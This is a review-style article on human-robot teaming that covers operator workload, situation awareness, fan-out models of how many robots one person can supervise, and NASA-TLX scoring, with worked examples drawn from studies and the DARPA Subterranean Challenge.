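# Human-robot teaming under high workload: perceived workload, reaction time and the design of autonomy

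## Supervising robots: workload, stress and situation awareness

In human-robot teaming, people and robots work together towards a shared goal. The person often exercises supervisory control, which means directing machines that act on their own between instructions, monitoring them and intervening when needed. Operators work this way with search-and-rescue robots, military drones, underwater vehicles and planetary rovers. Human factors researchers, who study how people perform within technical systems, examine what helps operators intervene correctly and in time, and what hinders them.

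In the Subterranean Challenge, run by DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, teams sent robots into underground courses to find hidden objects. Once the robots had entered, only one person per team could communicate with them. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) explains that this rule was meant to minimise human intervention and push the teams towards more autonomy. A report scored only if it placed the object within five metres of its true position. In the early rounds, a team could file at most 40 reports for 20 objects, according to *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), so the supervisor could not pass on every possible sighting.

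Suppose one supervisor has four robots underground. One gets stuck against rubble just as another sends back an image that may show a missing backpack. The supervisor has to work out why the first robot has stopped and also approve or discard the find, a duty that *CERBERUS* (2022) describes. Software can help the supervisor notice a stuck robot. The system in *NeBula* (2021) tracked whether a robot was stuck or tilted, but the supervisor still had to shift attention to that single robot to interact with it. In this example, doing so would delay the decision about the backpack.

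The supervisor can free the robot by teleoperation, which means steering it directly from a distance, or by remote assistance, which means giving it advice while it continues to drive itself, such as a hint about which side of the rubble to try. The term "remote assistance" is used mostly for road vehicles. In the contest's final, Team MARBLE's supervisor used a robot's camera to steer it through dense fog in which it could not plan a path. The supervisor then returned it to autonomy, and it explored new areas and reported six more objects, according to *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023). The team had deployed only four robots because a larger fleet might have left the supervisor less able to deal with any one robot's problems.

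*Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, uses the engineer Thomas Sheridan's list of a supervisor's five roles: planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the outcome. How much monitoring and intervening a mission needs depends on how well the supervisor planned and instructed the machine beforehand.

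### Task demand, perceived workload and stress

Researchers define workload inconsistently. Rey-Becerra, Tegtmeier and colleagues (2026), in *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention*, cite a count of more than 60 definitions of mental workload. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, proposed an inclusive definition, roughly the degree to which a task activates a person's finite mental resources over time. It's safer to distinguish task demand from perceived workload. Task demand is what the job objectively sets: the number of robots, the rate of events and the time allowed. Perceived workload is how demanding operators say the job is, usually on a questionnaire.

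Stress differs from workload. *Stress, Cognition, and Human Performance* (Staal, 2004), a review for NASA, adopts the psychologist Joseph McGrath's definition, in which stress arises from the interaction between a person's perceptions of a demand, their ability to cope with it, and the importance of coping. By this definition, a supervisor can be very busy without being stressed if they trust themselves to manage, while another can be stressed with little to do. The international standard ISO 10075-1 instead defines "mental stress" as everything external that affects a person mentally, and "mental strain" as its immediate effect within them. Anyone comparing studies has to check which definition each one uses.

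People doing the same task can report very different workloads. Szalma and Teo (2012), in *Spatial and temporal task characteristics as stress*, had 318 students watch for certain pairs of digits on one, two, four or eight displays, at one of four speeds, and then rate their workload from 0 to 100. With four displays and 12 events a minute, the average rating was 37, with a standard deviation of 23. A student one standard deviation above that average gave a rating of 60, which is higher than the average of 56 in the hardest condition, eight displays at 20 events a minute. Some of this spread must come from how people use rating scales, but a single operator's score is still a weak guide to how demanding the task was.

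Workload ratings are a weak guide to how well the operator is doing. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, compared the ratings with ten measures of performance on tasks that demand attention. People who reported more load did reliably worse on only four of the ten. In one of the studies, 150 participants carried out a simulated surveillance mission with an unmanned ground vehicle. Those who reported more load spotted somewhat fewer changes (a correlation of −0.23) but were no worse at spotting threats (−0.02). These correlations compare different people, so they don't show how one person's performance changes as the load rises, and Matthews and colleagues cite some stronger links within individuals.

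Yeh and Wickens (1984), in *Why Do Performance and Subjective Workload Measures Dissociate?*, drew on three experiments to explain why workload ratings and performance diverge. Ratings mostly follow the number of tasks a person is doing at once, and they reflect competition between those tasks less well than performance does. Investing more effort can also improve performance while raising the rating. If this carries over to robots, a supervisor with many easy robots might report high workload but perform well, and one with two tasks that compete with each other might not notice how much each interferes with the other.

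### Why overload harms performance

Most explanations begin with limited attention. In 1973 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed that people divide a single limited pool of mental capacity among their tasks, so any capacity spent on the stuck robot is unavailable for the image. Christopher Wickens, another psychologist, expressed performance as the ratio of resources to task difficulty. This ratio describes performance but cannot predict it, because there is no independent measure of the resources.

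Wickens's multiple resource theory explains why some pairs of tasks clash and others hardly interfere, which a single pool of resources does not easily explain. Prewett, Johnson and colleagues (2010) apply the theory to robot operators in *Managing workload in human–robot interaction*. It separates resources by stage of work (perceiving and thinking draw on one supply, responding on another), by sense (sight or hearing), and by the form of the information (spatial or verbal). Tasks interfere more when they draw on the same supply. An operator can confirm a command aloud while following a robot by eye with little interference, but two video feeds interfere with each other because both need sight. A text alert can get in the way of a conversation with a teammate because both need language.

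The supervisor underground takes in camera images, maps and status text by eye, so the theory suggests that a spoken warning that a robot is stuck should interfere less than another flashing icon, unless the supervisor is talking. However, the psychologist David Navon objected that there were no reliable tools for testing the theory's claims and that it could not be proved false, because one can always conclude that two tasks that clash shared a resource. Staal also reports the view that resource models describe more than they explain. Designers can still use the theory as a rule of thumb about which tasks to keep apart, provided that they test the result.

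Overload can also go unnoticed for a while because people try harder. Staal cites the psychologist Anthony Gaillard's finding that extra effort can sustain performance for brief periods before physical and psychological strain builds up. Robert Hockey called the result a latent decrement, meaning that the output looks normal but the person is working harder to maintain it and has less capacity left for the next problem. A supervisor who has barely kept four robots going for an hour may look exactly like one who has done so easily, until another problem arises.

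Workload ratings cannot be counted on to warn that an operator's performance is about to collapse. A theory of stress by Peter Hancock and Joel Warm predicts that discomfort rises before performance falls, but Szalma and Teo did not find this sequence in an experiment designed to test it. At the extreme, the ratings barely changed while accuracy collapsed. With eight displays, students at 16 events a minute caught 49% of the signals and gave an average workload rating of 52. At 20 events a minute, they caught 28% and gave an average rating of 56. Watching digits for 12 minutes is very different from supervising robots, and the sequence may well hold for other tasks.

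Trying harder improves performance on some tasks, but on others the quality of the information limits performance regardless of effort. Szalma and Teo concluded that adding displays had brought their students to this limit. The students reported more effort but became slower and less accurate. A supervisor who cannot tell from an unclear image whether the robot is on its side needs a better image or a tilt reading.

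### Too little to do, and the inverted U

Underload harms performance through a different mechanism. Longo and colleagues' survey includes the theory of malleable attentional resources, which holds that attentional capacity itself shrinks when a task demands little. On this theory, an operator who has watched four robots drive without incident would have less attention to give a sudden failure than a busier colleague would. Rey-Becerra and colleagues heard something similar from six dispatchers at a German energy company, who described monotony and reduced attention in quiet periods and a flood of information during network failures. The dispatchers found the sudden change from calm to pressure especially exhausting. Six interviews are too few to establish how common the problem is, but the dispatchers' work follows a pattern similar to a robot supervisor's.

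Hooey, Kaber and colleagues (2017), in *The Underpinnings of Workload in Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, treat overload, underload and the spikes between them as separate concerns for designers. They add that the boundaries are still hard to define objectively.

One could draw all this as an inverted U, with performance peaking at moderate arousal and falling on either side. The curve is usually named after Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, who in 1908 used electric shocks of varying strength to train mice to choose a white doorway over a black one. They did not measure the mice's arousal, and other psychologists added that interpretation decades later.

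The familiar drawing also leaves out task difficulty, which was half of the finding. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* traces the omission to Donald Hebb, whose illustration in the 1950s showed only a curve. *A review of music performance anxiety in the lens of stress models* points out that high arousal in the original experiments did not harm performance on easy tasks, but did as the tasks became harder.

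Later evidence is mixed. Staal cites one study across several mental tasks that supported a steady decline in performance as stress rises, and other work that supported an inverted U, with underload at one end and overload at the other. Different stressors also impair performance in different ways. In experiments by Donald Broadbent, loss of sleep slowed people down without making them less accurate, while noise and heat made them less accurate without slowing them. Arousal alone can hardly account for both effects. Staal concluded that the inverted U was no longer useful as a single, absolute theory, though Longo and colleagues still list among current accounts a moderate optimum that shifts with skill, familiarity and task complexity.

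Underload is harmful whichever side of that dispute is right. But the critics give reason to doubt that any single moderate level of workload suits every operator and every job.

### Situation awareness

To help a robot, the supervisor needs situation awareness (SA), which has three levels in the standard account by the engineer Mica Endsley: perceiving what matters, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. For example, a supervisor might perceive that a robot's position has not changed for a minute, understand that it has caught a leg on the rubble and is not waiting for a radio link, and anticipate that another push forward will tip it over. Someone can succeed at one level and fail at the next. A supervisor who has reached only the first might think it sensible to tell the robot to drive on.

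Even perception is less reliable than it feels. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Raja Parasuraman and others in which people monitored video from an air vehicle and a ground vehicle, and also had to report when the icon of a known target moved on a map. They missed these movements most often when they were distracted by the ground vehicle stopping and its status bar flashing. In another study that Chen and colleagues review, pilots detected only about 30% of the changes that should have made them revise a flight plan. Operators who do detect a change may still not see its relevance.

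Blaming an operator's error on lost situation awareness (SA) is circular if the error is the only evidence of the loss, so researchers need to measure SA separately from the outcome. It also helps to distinguish SA from the effort of building it, which is the time and attention it takes an operator to work out what a robot is doing and what it needs. Two displays may leave operators equally well informed, even if one takes three seconds to understand and the other takes thirty. Automation can increase this effort, because an operator who had no reason to follow a robot has more to catch up on when it fails.

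### Reaction time, intervention time and reliability

Reaction time is the time from a simple signal to a simple response, and researchers often use it as a measure of spare attention. Intervention time is much longer. It runs from the moment a robot needs help to the moment a correct instruction takes effect, and one can write it as a sum:

intervention time = noticing + reorienting + deciding + acting + network delay

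Reorienting, the switch from one robot's situation to another's, can take up a large share of an operator's response time. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment with a simulated robot game in which switching between tasks slowed people's responses by several seconds. By comparison, the students in Szalma and Teo's study needed about one second to respond to a signal on a single display. Network delay adds time both when the image travels to the operator and when the command travels to the robot. In the studies that Prewett and colleagues reviewed, longer delays also generally went with less efficient work and more errors.

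In a hypothetical case, a supervisor takes 8 seconds to notice a stuck robot, 12 to reorient, 5 to decide and 3 to act, and the network adds 1, for a total of 29 seconds. Halving the reorientation time would save 6 seconds, while halving a half-second reaction time would save only a quarter of a second.

Speed alone is not the goal, however. The reliability of human control is how often the operator gives a correct intervention within the time available:

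reliability = probability (the intervention is correct and intervention time ≤ time available)

Both conditions have to hold at once. In Szalma and Teo's results with eight displays, the typical response time to a detected signal fell from 2.05 seconds at the slowest pace to 1.62 at the fastest, but the share of signals detected also fell, from 55% to 28%. A test of reaction time alone would have recorded an improvement. Averages can also mislead. A supervisor who needs 29 seconds on average, with a limit of 30, will often miss the limit if the times vary much. The limit depends partly on the robot's design, because a robot that can stop safely and wait gives its supervisor longer than one that is sliding down a slope.

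A designer can remove tasks from the operator, make the situation easier to grasp, or keep the operator involved. Removing tasks frees attention, and Prewett and colleagues expect automation to reduce the demand for responses more than the demand on perception. But the operator still has to monitor the automation and sort out its failures, which Hooey and colleagues note can sometimes be more work than manual control. A clearer display should help the operator notice and reorient faster, and these steps may take up most of the time, but it may also add to an already heavy visual load. Keeping the operator involved maintains awareness but requires constant attention, which reduces fan-out, the number of robots that one person can supervise effectively.

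The contest teams mixed all three. Team MARBLE's software filtered out doubtful sightings before they reached the supervisor, who still took the controls in the fog. Team CERBERUS replaced several computers with one that brought together the robots, maps and reports. A contest run cannot separate the effect of one such choice from the effects of the others or of the supervisor's skill.

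## Models of how many robots one person can supervise

Each robot takes up some of its operator's time, which limits how many robots one person can supervise. Researchers estimate this limit, called the fan-out, mainly from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can run without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator must then attend to the robot to restore acceptable performance. Robotaxi companies face the same problem when deciding how many vehicles to assign to each remote agent.

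### The original formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the share of an operator's time that one robot takes up. The robot runs alone for its neglect time, occupies the operator for the interaction time, and then runs alone again. Over one such cycle, the share is:

attention demand = interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time)

If each robot takes a tenth of the operator's time, ten robots take all of it. Fan-out is therefore the reciprocal of attention demand:

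fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, reach the same result by counting. While one robot runs alone, the operator can help others in turn. If three interactions fit into that neglect time, the operator can manage four robots, the first plus the three others.

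A robot that runs alone for 300 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention occupies the operator for 30 of every 330 seconds. That is one eleventh of the operator's time, so the robot's fan-out is 11. With eleven such robots, the operator would work without a break and finish with each robot just as the next one needed help.

That timetable assumes that the robots are identical and independent and that their requests arrive evenly spaced. Crandall and colleagues call robots independent when no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. The timetable also assumes that the operator notices each request at once and spends no longer on each robot in a team of eleven than in a team of two.

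For teams with different kinds of robots, Crandall and colleagues replace the formula with a test. A team is feasible only if each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. If one robot needs attention every 20 seconds, the team cannot include another that takes 30 seconds to help, even if the rest can run alone for an hour.

Crandall and colleagues also found that predictions based on neglect and interaction times can underestimate performance when robots are not independent. They measured these times with 13 people and used them to predict how quickly another 24 would collect nine goals with three simulated robots. The predictions were close in simple mazes, but people finished much sooner than predicted in complex mazes with less autonomous robots. Any robot could collect any goal, so people stationed their robots in different areas and ignored each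 one until a goal appeared nearby.

A robot's neglect time gets shorter in cluttered surroundings or when the operator insists on a higher standard of performance. It also depends on how the robot takes instructions. In a simulation that Crandall and colleagues ran with 40 students, robots that followed a series of waypoints still worked at about 40% of capacity after 30 seconds without attention, while robots that needed an instruction at every junction had fallen to about zero.

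It is also hard to measure. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, first placed a simulated robot at random, gave it a random goal and timed how long it kept making progress. This gave much longer neglect times than they saw in actual use. Users stepped in early, sometimes to keep a robot out of a dead end and sometimes because they did not trust it to get around small obstacles. Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command:

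fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time is neglect time plus any time the robot spends working during the interaction. If the robot works throughout the interaction, as a car does while someone steers it, this version gives the same fan-out as the original formula. If the robot stands still while the operator helps it, fan-out is one robot lower.

Olsen and Wood tested their version of the formula in races with cash prizes. Eight people searched mazes for ten targets, and each person had 18 simulated robots available. The average number of active robots rose from 1.5 with the simplest robots to 5.1 with robots that could plan a route around obstacles. Olsen and Wood did not measure interaction time directly, because most of it goes on in the user's head. Dividing activity time by the number of active robots gave roughly the same interaction effort for all three types of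 robot, which fits the formula, since the controls were identical. This did not hold for the simplest robots when the maze no longer fitted on the screen and people could barely keep more than one robot going.

Designers still use this version. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, used it to choose its fleet size. In pilot sessions, replanning a route took about 51 seconds, and a manual takeover took about 38 seconds, including 5 seconds to regain situation awareness. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. These averages don't account for events such as a collision warning that arrives while the supervisor is replanning a route.

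### Adding the time that robots wait

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (unmanned aerial vehicles), added such delays to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

Wait time is how long a robot that needs help waits because the operator is busy or has not noticed the problem. If two robots need help at once, the second waits in a queue until the operator has finished with the first. Noticing a problem can take the operator from seconds to minutes. Faster interactions shorten the queue but do little to reduce the time a robot waits to be noticed.

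Reorienting, deciding and giving the command all count as interaction time, not wait time. Cummings and Mitchell tracked the cursor and mouse clicks. This let them identify which aircraft a person was working on, but not when the person had understood the problem. Their data therefore cannot show how much time a clearer display would save by speeding up reorientation.

Suppose each robot in the earlier example also waits for 30 seconds. The table compares two improvements, better alerts and quicker controls.

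| Case | Neglect time | Interaction time | Wait time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting | 300 s | 30 s | 0 s | 11 |
| With waiting | 300 s | 30 s | 30 s | 6 |
| Better alerts | 300 s | 30 s | 10 s | 8.5 |
| Quicker controls | 300 s | 15 s | 30 s | 7.7 |

Better alerts have the larger effect here because they save 20 seconds, while halving the interaction time saves 15. The formula treats a second of waiting and a second of interaction alike. In practice, quicker controls would also shorten the queue, so the last row probably understates their value.

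Giving interaction time and wait time equal weight is questionable, because helping a robot uses the operator's time but a robot's waiting does not. When robots queue, the formula counts the same seconds twice, once as interaction with the first robot and once as waiting by the second. Cummings and Mitchell say they wanted a more conservative upper limit, not an accurate prediction. The wait-time term is best understood as a penalty for leaving robots without help. Wait time also changes with team size, so a measurement with four robots will probably underestimate the wait with eight.

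### How long the waits were

In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission against enemy air defences. Nine of them were officer cadets or serving officers, and none had operated real unmanned aircraft. The aircraft flew themselves, while the participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Each person completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven replanning events and one with 13, using one of four levels of decision support:

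- Manual support listed the schedule as a table of text.
- Passive support showed the same schedule as a coloured timeline.
- Active support added warnings of busy periods ahead and recommended changes to avoid them.
- Superactive support used the timeline too, but the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

Aircraft spent 63% of their wait time in the easier session, and 72% in the harder one, waiting for the operator to notice a problem. Wait time here includes the time aircraft waited during an interaction while the operator decided what to do. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the harder session into their formula, predicted capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the decision support. The smallest drop was with superactive support, so operators left problems unnoticed even when the computer handled the firing.

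These falls in capacity were calculated, and adding any waiting time to the denominator necessarily lowers the estimate. Everyone supervised four aircraft, so the experiment did not establish how many they could have managed. Only three people used each level of support, so one unusually slow person could have changed the result for that level. Unnoticed waiting rose significantly from the easier session to the harder one, but the overall differences between the levels of support were not significant.

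Cummings and Mitchell report average waits of 264 seconds for unnoticed problems, 35 for queues and 82 for decisions during interactions, but do not state whether these are per event or per session. They are probably session totals, because the 264 seconds make up 69% of the sum, which falls between the 63% and 72% reported for the two sessions. If so, people overlooked problems for a total of nearly four and a half minutes in half an hour.

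The measured times don't carry over directly to real missions, because the simulation ran several times faster than real time. The software also recorded a problem as unnoticed whenever an aircraft needed help and the operator was inactive, though the operator may have spent some of that time thinking.

In the harder session, users of active support left problems unnoticed for significantly longer than users of superactive support, and their aircraft spent longer in queues. Cummings and Mitchell had expected active support to reduce unnoticed problems by keeping people involved. But whenever its users had nothing specific to do, they fixated on the busy periods that the computer predicted and kept asking to move the deadlines for targets. Each recommendation resolved one conflict in the schedule but sometimes created another, so there could always be something left to fix. Meanwhile, the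 users lost track of the aircraft, and several difficult replanning jobs piled up late in the session. A display that forecasts workload might avoid this by showing operators when the schedule is good enough to leave alone.

### What the operator believes about the robot

Neglect time, as researchers usually measure it, mixes how long a robot can operate alone with how long the operator is willing to leave it alone. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) separate the two in *Fan-Out Revisited*. In their model, the time a robot can operate alone sets an upper limit, the potential fan-out. The actual fan-out also depends on how long the human thinks the robot can operate alone, and it falls further below the limit as this estimate becomes less accurate.

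The older formulas can illustrate the idea, although they are not the new model's equations. Suppose again that a robot can run alone for 300 seconds and needs 30 seconds of attention. An operator who trusts it for only 120 seconds returns to it much too often, and using 120 seconds as the neglect time lowers fan-out from 11 to 5. Another operator trusts it for 400 seconds and so leaves it stuck for 100, which gives a fan-out of 3.3 when those 100 seconds are entered as wait time in Cummings and Mitchell's formula.

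In Perkins and colleagues' study, the new model predicted fan-out more accurately than the two most common older models, both of which overestimated it. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed the improvement in a different setting. It also showed that the new model still has an upper bound after calibration for measurement error, while the older models have none.

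*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025), a dissertation with three experiments, concludes that team size depends on how well the operator's attention matches the robots' abilities, and not on autonomy alone. If so, a company will gain little from making its robots more autonomous while its operators still check them as often as before. Olsen and Goodrich had already noticed that people step in much sooner when they do not trust a robot, and had called for more research on this. The new model represents this effect separately, but the evidence for the model comes from a single research programme, and a test by another group would make it more convincing.

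The dissertation also extends the model to operators who command robots in groups, whereas the older formulas assume that people deal with one robot at a time. Group commands make larger teams possible, but the operator can observe and direct each robot less well. The journalist Michelle Hampson reports that trials with drone swarms also suggest that the number of robots may matter less than past theories held.

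### Too high or too low?

Cummings and Mitchell, like Perkins and colleagues, consider the original formula too optimistic. Mau (2007) argues in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* that it is too pessimistic. Because tasks vary in length and a good schedule can take advantage of that, Mau treats the supposed upper limit as a lower limit on the largest team a person can manage in any practical situation.

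Imagine that two robots need help at the same moment, one for 10 minutes and the other for 5. If the operator starts with the longer job, the robots are out of action for 10 and 15 minutes, a total of 25. Starting with the shorter job reduces the total to 20. Mau and Dolan, in *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control*, extended this to requests that arrive at different times. With two robots, the operator should interrupt the first job for the second only if:

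length of second job + 2 × delay between the requests < length of first job

The delay counts twice. Mau and Dolan assume that an interrupted job has to start again from the beginning, so switching wastes the time already spent on it. The second robot's remaining wait for the first job to finish would also be shorter by the same amount.

In one simulation, 25 robots each asked for help once at a random moment within 180 units of time. Each job took about 5, 25 or 45 units. Dividing 180 by the average job length of 25 gives a prediction of 7.2 jobs. A simulated operator who helped robots in order of arrival finished 6.6 jobs on average, and one who followed the scheduling rule finished 11.1. When all the jobs took close to 15 units, the prediction was 12 jobs and the rule made little difference. The operator finished 11.6 jobs with the rule and 10.9 without it.

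However, finishing 11 jobs in one period does not mean that a person can sustain a team of 11 robots. The rule reaches 11 by favouring short jobs, so robots with long jobs are more likely to be still waiting at the end. If eight of the 25 robots, about a third, had 5-unit jobs, the operator would need about 40 units to deal with them all. On a longer mission, the postponed jobs would pile up unless the operator had quiet spells to catch up.

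The reduction in downtime is better evidence for scheduling. The rule reduced total downtime by about 30% compared with helping robots in order of arrival when jobs were similar in length, and by up to 54% when they varied widely. However, no people took part, and the simulated operator always followed the list, knew how long every job would take and treated all jobs as equally important. Under this rule, a robot sliding down a slope would have to wait if rescuing it took longer than giving another robot a routine instruction.

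Experiments with people suggest that the formula can give too high or too low a number, depending on how one measures neglect time. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, had 12 people supervise teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. They did best with four to six. The original formula gave a number in that range only when the times came from teams of six or eight. Times from smaller teams gave too low a number, partly because people with few robots micromanaged them, which shortened neglect time.

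Olsen and Wood had the reverse problem when they measured how long a robot could run by itself, because real users stepped in sooner. Perkins and colleagues' distinction between what a robot can do and what its operator expects helps explain both errors. Using the version of the formula with wait time, Crandall and Cummings estimated about the same number of robots whichever team they measured, and that number was too low. This is consistent with the formula penalising waiting too heavily.

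Mau is probably right that good scheduling can recover some capacity when jobs vary in length. But the simulations do not show that real operators exceed the formula's limit, and people do not schedule as the simulated operator did. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011), 16 people sent robots into a building to collect objects and had to get them out before time ran out. With eight robots available, most people sent in more than they could manage and lost some. They could have done better by leaving a few outside, but only three did.

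A computer could schedule which robot the operator should help next. Crandall and colleagues recommend using such schedules as guidance, so that operators can still apply their own judgement and experience. They found that imposing a schedule on the operator was not enough, because small changes in the situation can make the underlying model wrong.

### The 70% rule and spare capacity

At the team size limit set by the original formula, an operator's utilisation, the share of working time spent actively engaged in a task, is 100%. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse above 70% utilisation. In one, US Navy personnel who had to control 16 missiles did worse on three measures of performance and had poorer situation awareness. The study's researchers compared this with air traffic controllers, who perform worse with 17 aircraft than with 10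 or 11. They proposed 70% as a threshold that might also hold for other kinds of supervisory control.

With 300 seconds of neglect time, 30 seconds of interaction time and no waiting, seven robots would keep the operator busy 64% of the time, and eight would do so 73% of the time. The 70% rule would therefore allow seven robots, compared with 11 under the original formula.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, helps to explain why problems start well before 100%. In its simplest model, requests arrive at random and vary randomly in length, and the average time in the queue is:

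average wait = interaction time × utilisation / (1 − utilisation)

With interactions of 30 seconds, the average wait is 30 seconds at 50% utilisation, 70 seconds at 70% and 270 seconds at 90%. A small team would have shorter queues, because a robot that is already waiting does not make another request. The wait grows faster as utilisation rises, but nothing changes abruptly at 70%, so that figure is a rule of thumb from experiments rather than a sharp boundary.

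An operator with low utilisation may still not be coping. Cummings and Mitchell counted a problem as unnoticed only while the participant was inactive, so the time that problems waited unnoticed would have made utilisation look lower. Someone who judged the participants by utilisation alone might have concluded that they could take on more aircraft.

Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, give another reason for staying below the limit, which is that operators can use spare time to improve the work of robots that do not yet need help. In their simulation, a robot's performance rises steadily while the operator attends to it and falls steadily afterwards. A fully loaded operator gets back to each robot only when its performance has reached the minimum. An operator with fewer robots can return earlier and raise their performance further. Whetten and colleagues measure the slack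 as:

free capacity = 1 − robots in use / fan-out

With a fan-out of 10, total performance peaked when the simulated operator had about 50% free capacity, so five robots achieved more than ten did. This held whether the operator spent much or little of the spare time helping robots.

Whetten and colleagues acknowledge that the 50% figure depends on the simulation's settings. A fully loaded operator in this simulation raises each robot to only a tenth of its maximum performance before moving on, so extra attention can improve performance a great deal. Robots that work close to their best after one short instruction would gain much less. The simulation also leaves out human errors and the time lost switching between robots.

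Whetten and colleagues' experiment with 48 people does not settle how many robots one person can supervise. In one condition, people searched for bombs and mines with 14 simulated robots, either alone or with a partner. Those with a partner answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander and rated their mental activity 36% lower, so they seem to have had attention to spare. But pairs found only about 31 mines on average, compared with 28 for people working alone. Whetten and colleagues suggest that the remaining mines became harder to find, so the pairs could not use their spare capacity.

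Too much spare capacity, or underload, also harms performance. Cummings and Mitchell's formula could capture this only as a longer wait time, which researchers would have to measure separately for small teams. The original formula and the 70% rule leave underload out, so an operator watching a single robot appears perfectly safe under either.

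## How workload and reaction time are measured

Command logs show when an operator acted, but not how hard they were working or whether they understood what the robots were doing. Researchers use questionnaires to measure perceived workload, reaction tests to estimate spare attention, and questions about the mission to test situation awareness. Some also record pupil size, heart activity or brain activity. These measures often give different results, so a new robot interface can score better on one without scoring better on another.

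### Scoring the NASA-TLX

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is the most widely used workload questionnaire. A team at NASA's Ames Research Center developed it in the 1980s, originally for aviation. After a task, operators rate its mental, physical and temporal demands and their own performance, effort and frustration. Each of the six scales runs from 0 to 100 in steps of five. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a high rating means operators think they did badly.

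In the original procedure, which NASA sets out in its manual, operators also compare the scales in pairs. There are 15 pairs, and for each one the operator picks the scale that contributed more to the workload of the task. The number of times they pick a scale, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight:

weighted score = sum of (rating × weight) / 15

Many researchers skip the pairs and simply average the ratings:

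raw score = sum of ratings / 6

The table shows how a supervisor might answer after a mission with four robots.

| Scale | What the operator rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding and searching | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | Physical activity | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance | Success, from good (0) to poor (100) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
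| Effort | How hard they had to work | 65 | 3 | 195 |
| Frustration | Irritation, stress and discouragement | 35 | 1 | 35 |
| Total | | 300 | 15 | 990 |

The raw score is 50 and the weighted score is 66, so anyone comparing two studies has to check which score each one reports.

NASA's team added the weights because people differ in what they count as workload. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) call the resulting range of weights arguably arbitrary in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, a review for researchers in human-computer interaction. An operator who compares the pairs of scales consistently always produces the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The most important scale then counts for a third of the score, even if it accounts for nearly all of the load, and the least important doesn't count at all.

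The weights also bring no reliable benefit. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006), a survey by one of the questionnaire's developers, found 29 studies that compared the weighted and raw scores. The raw score was more sensitive to differences between tasks in some studies, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. Babaei and colleagues say researchers now recommend the raw score.

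### What the score can miss

Two operators can get the same score for different reasons. If a second supervisor gives ratings of 30 for mental demand, 10 for physical demand, 20 for temporal demand, 80 for performance, 70 for effort and 90 for frustration, the raw score is also 50. The first supervisor was short of time and had too much to think about, and might do better with fewer robots. Fewer robots would probably not help the second, who had plenty of time but could not get the robots to do what was needed. Hart considers the separate ratings one of the questionnaire's continuing strengths because they help designers find the source of a problem.

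An average also treats ten points of frustration as equal to ten points of time pressure. *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* disputes whether this arithmetic is valid. The steps within a single scale may also be unequal. Babaei and colleagues cite evidence that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload rises, so a score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than a score of 60.

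Operators usually fill in the questionnaire from memory after the task. If a supervisor had 55 quiet minutes and five frantic ones, it is unclear whether the score should reflect the peak, the average or the total, and ratings seem to mix all three. Matthews and colleagues warn that peaks can influence the result disproportionately. Having operators give their ratings while watching a replay may help. According to NASA's manual, such ratings correlated highly with those given during the task in two simulations, one of them of supervisory control. This means people ranked the episodes similarly both times, though their replay ratings could still have been higher or lower overall.

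Ratings also depend on what the operator is comparing the task with. Hart notes that a very different experience just beforehand can influence a rating, and that people adjust their use of the scale to the range of tasks in the experiment. Supervising four robots may seem easy after supervising eight and hard after supervising one. Researchers can reduce the problem by giving everyone the same reference tasks and varying the order of the sessions.

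This makes it difficult to say what score is too high. In 2006, Hart thought a useful "redline" across tasks was still a long way off. Babaei and colleagues cite a later review of 556 papers in which scores averaged 42, but the average varied with the type of work, the technology and the region. In two other samples, people who only waited gave average scores of 12.0 and 14.8. A designer can therefore tell that a score of 50 is fairly ordinary, but not whether that workload is safe.

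### Reaction time and the detection response task

Reaction tests measure spare attention without relying on self-ratings. If attention is limited, a person who is using most of it on the main task should respond more slowly to an unrelated signal, known as a probe. The test can show a difference in workload between two conditions even when the person does the main task equally well in both. Reaction time also has a true zero and equal units, unlike a rating.

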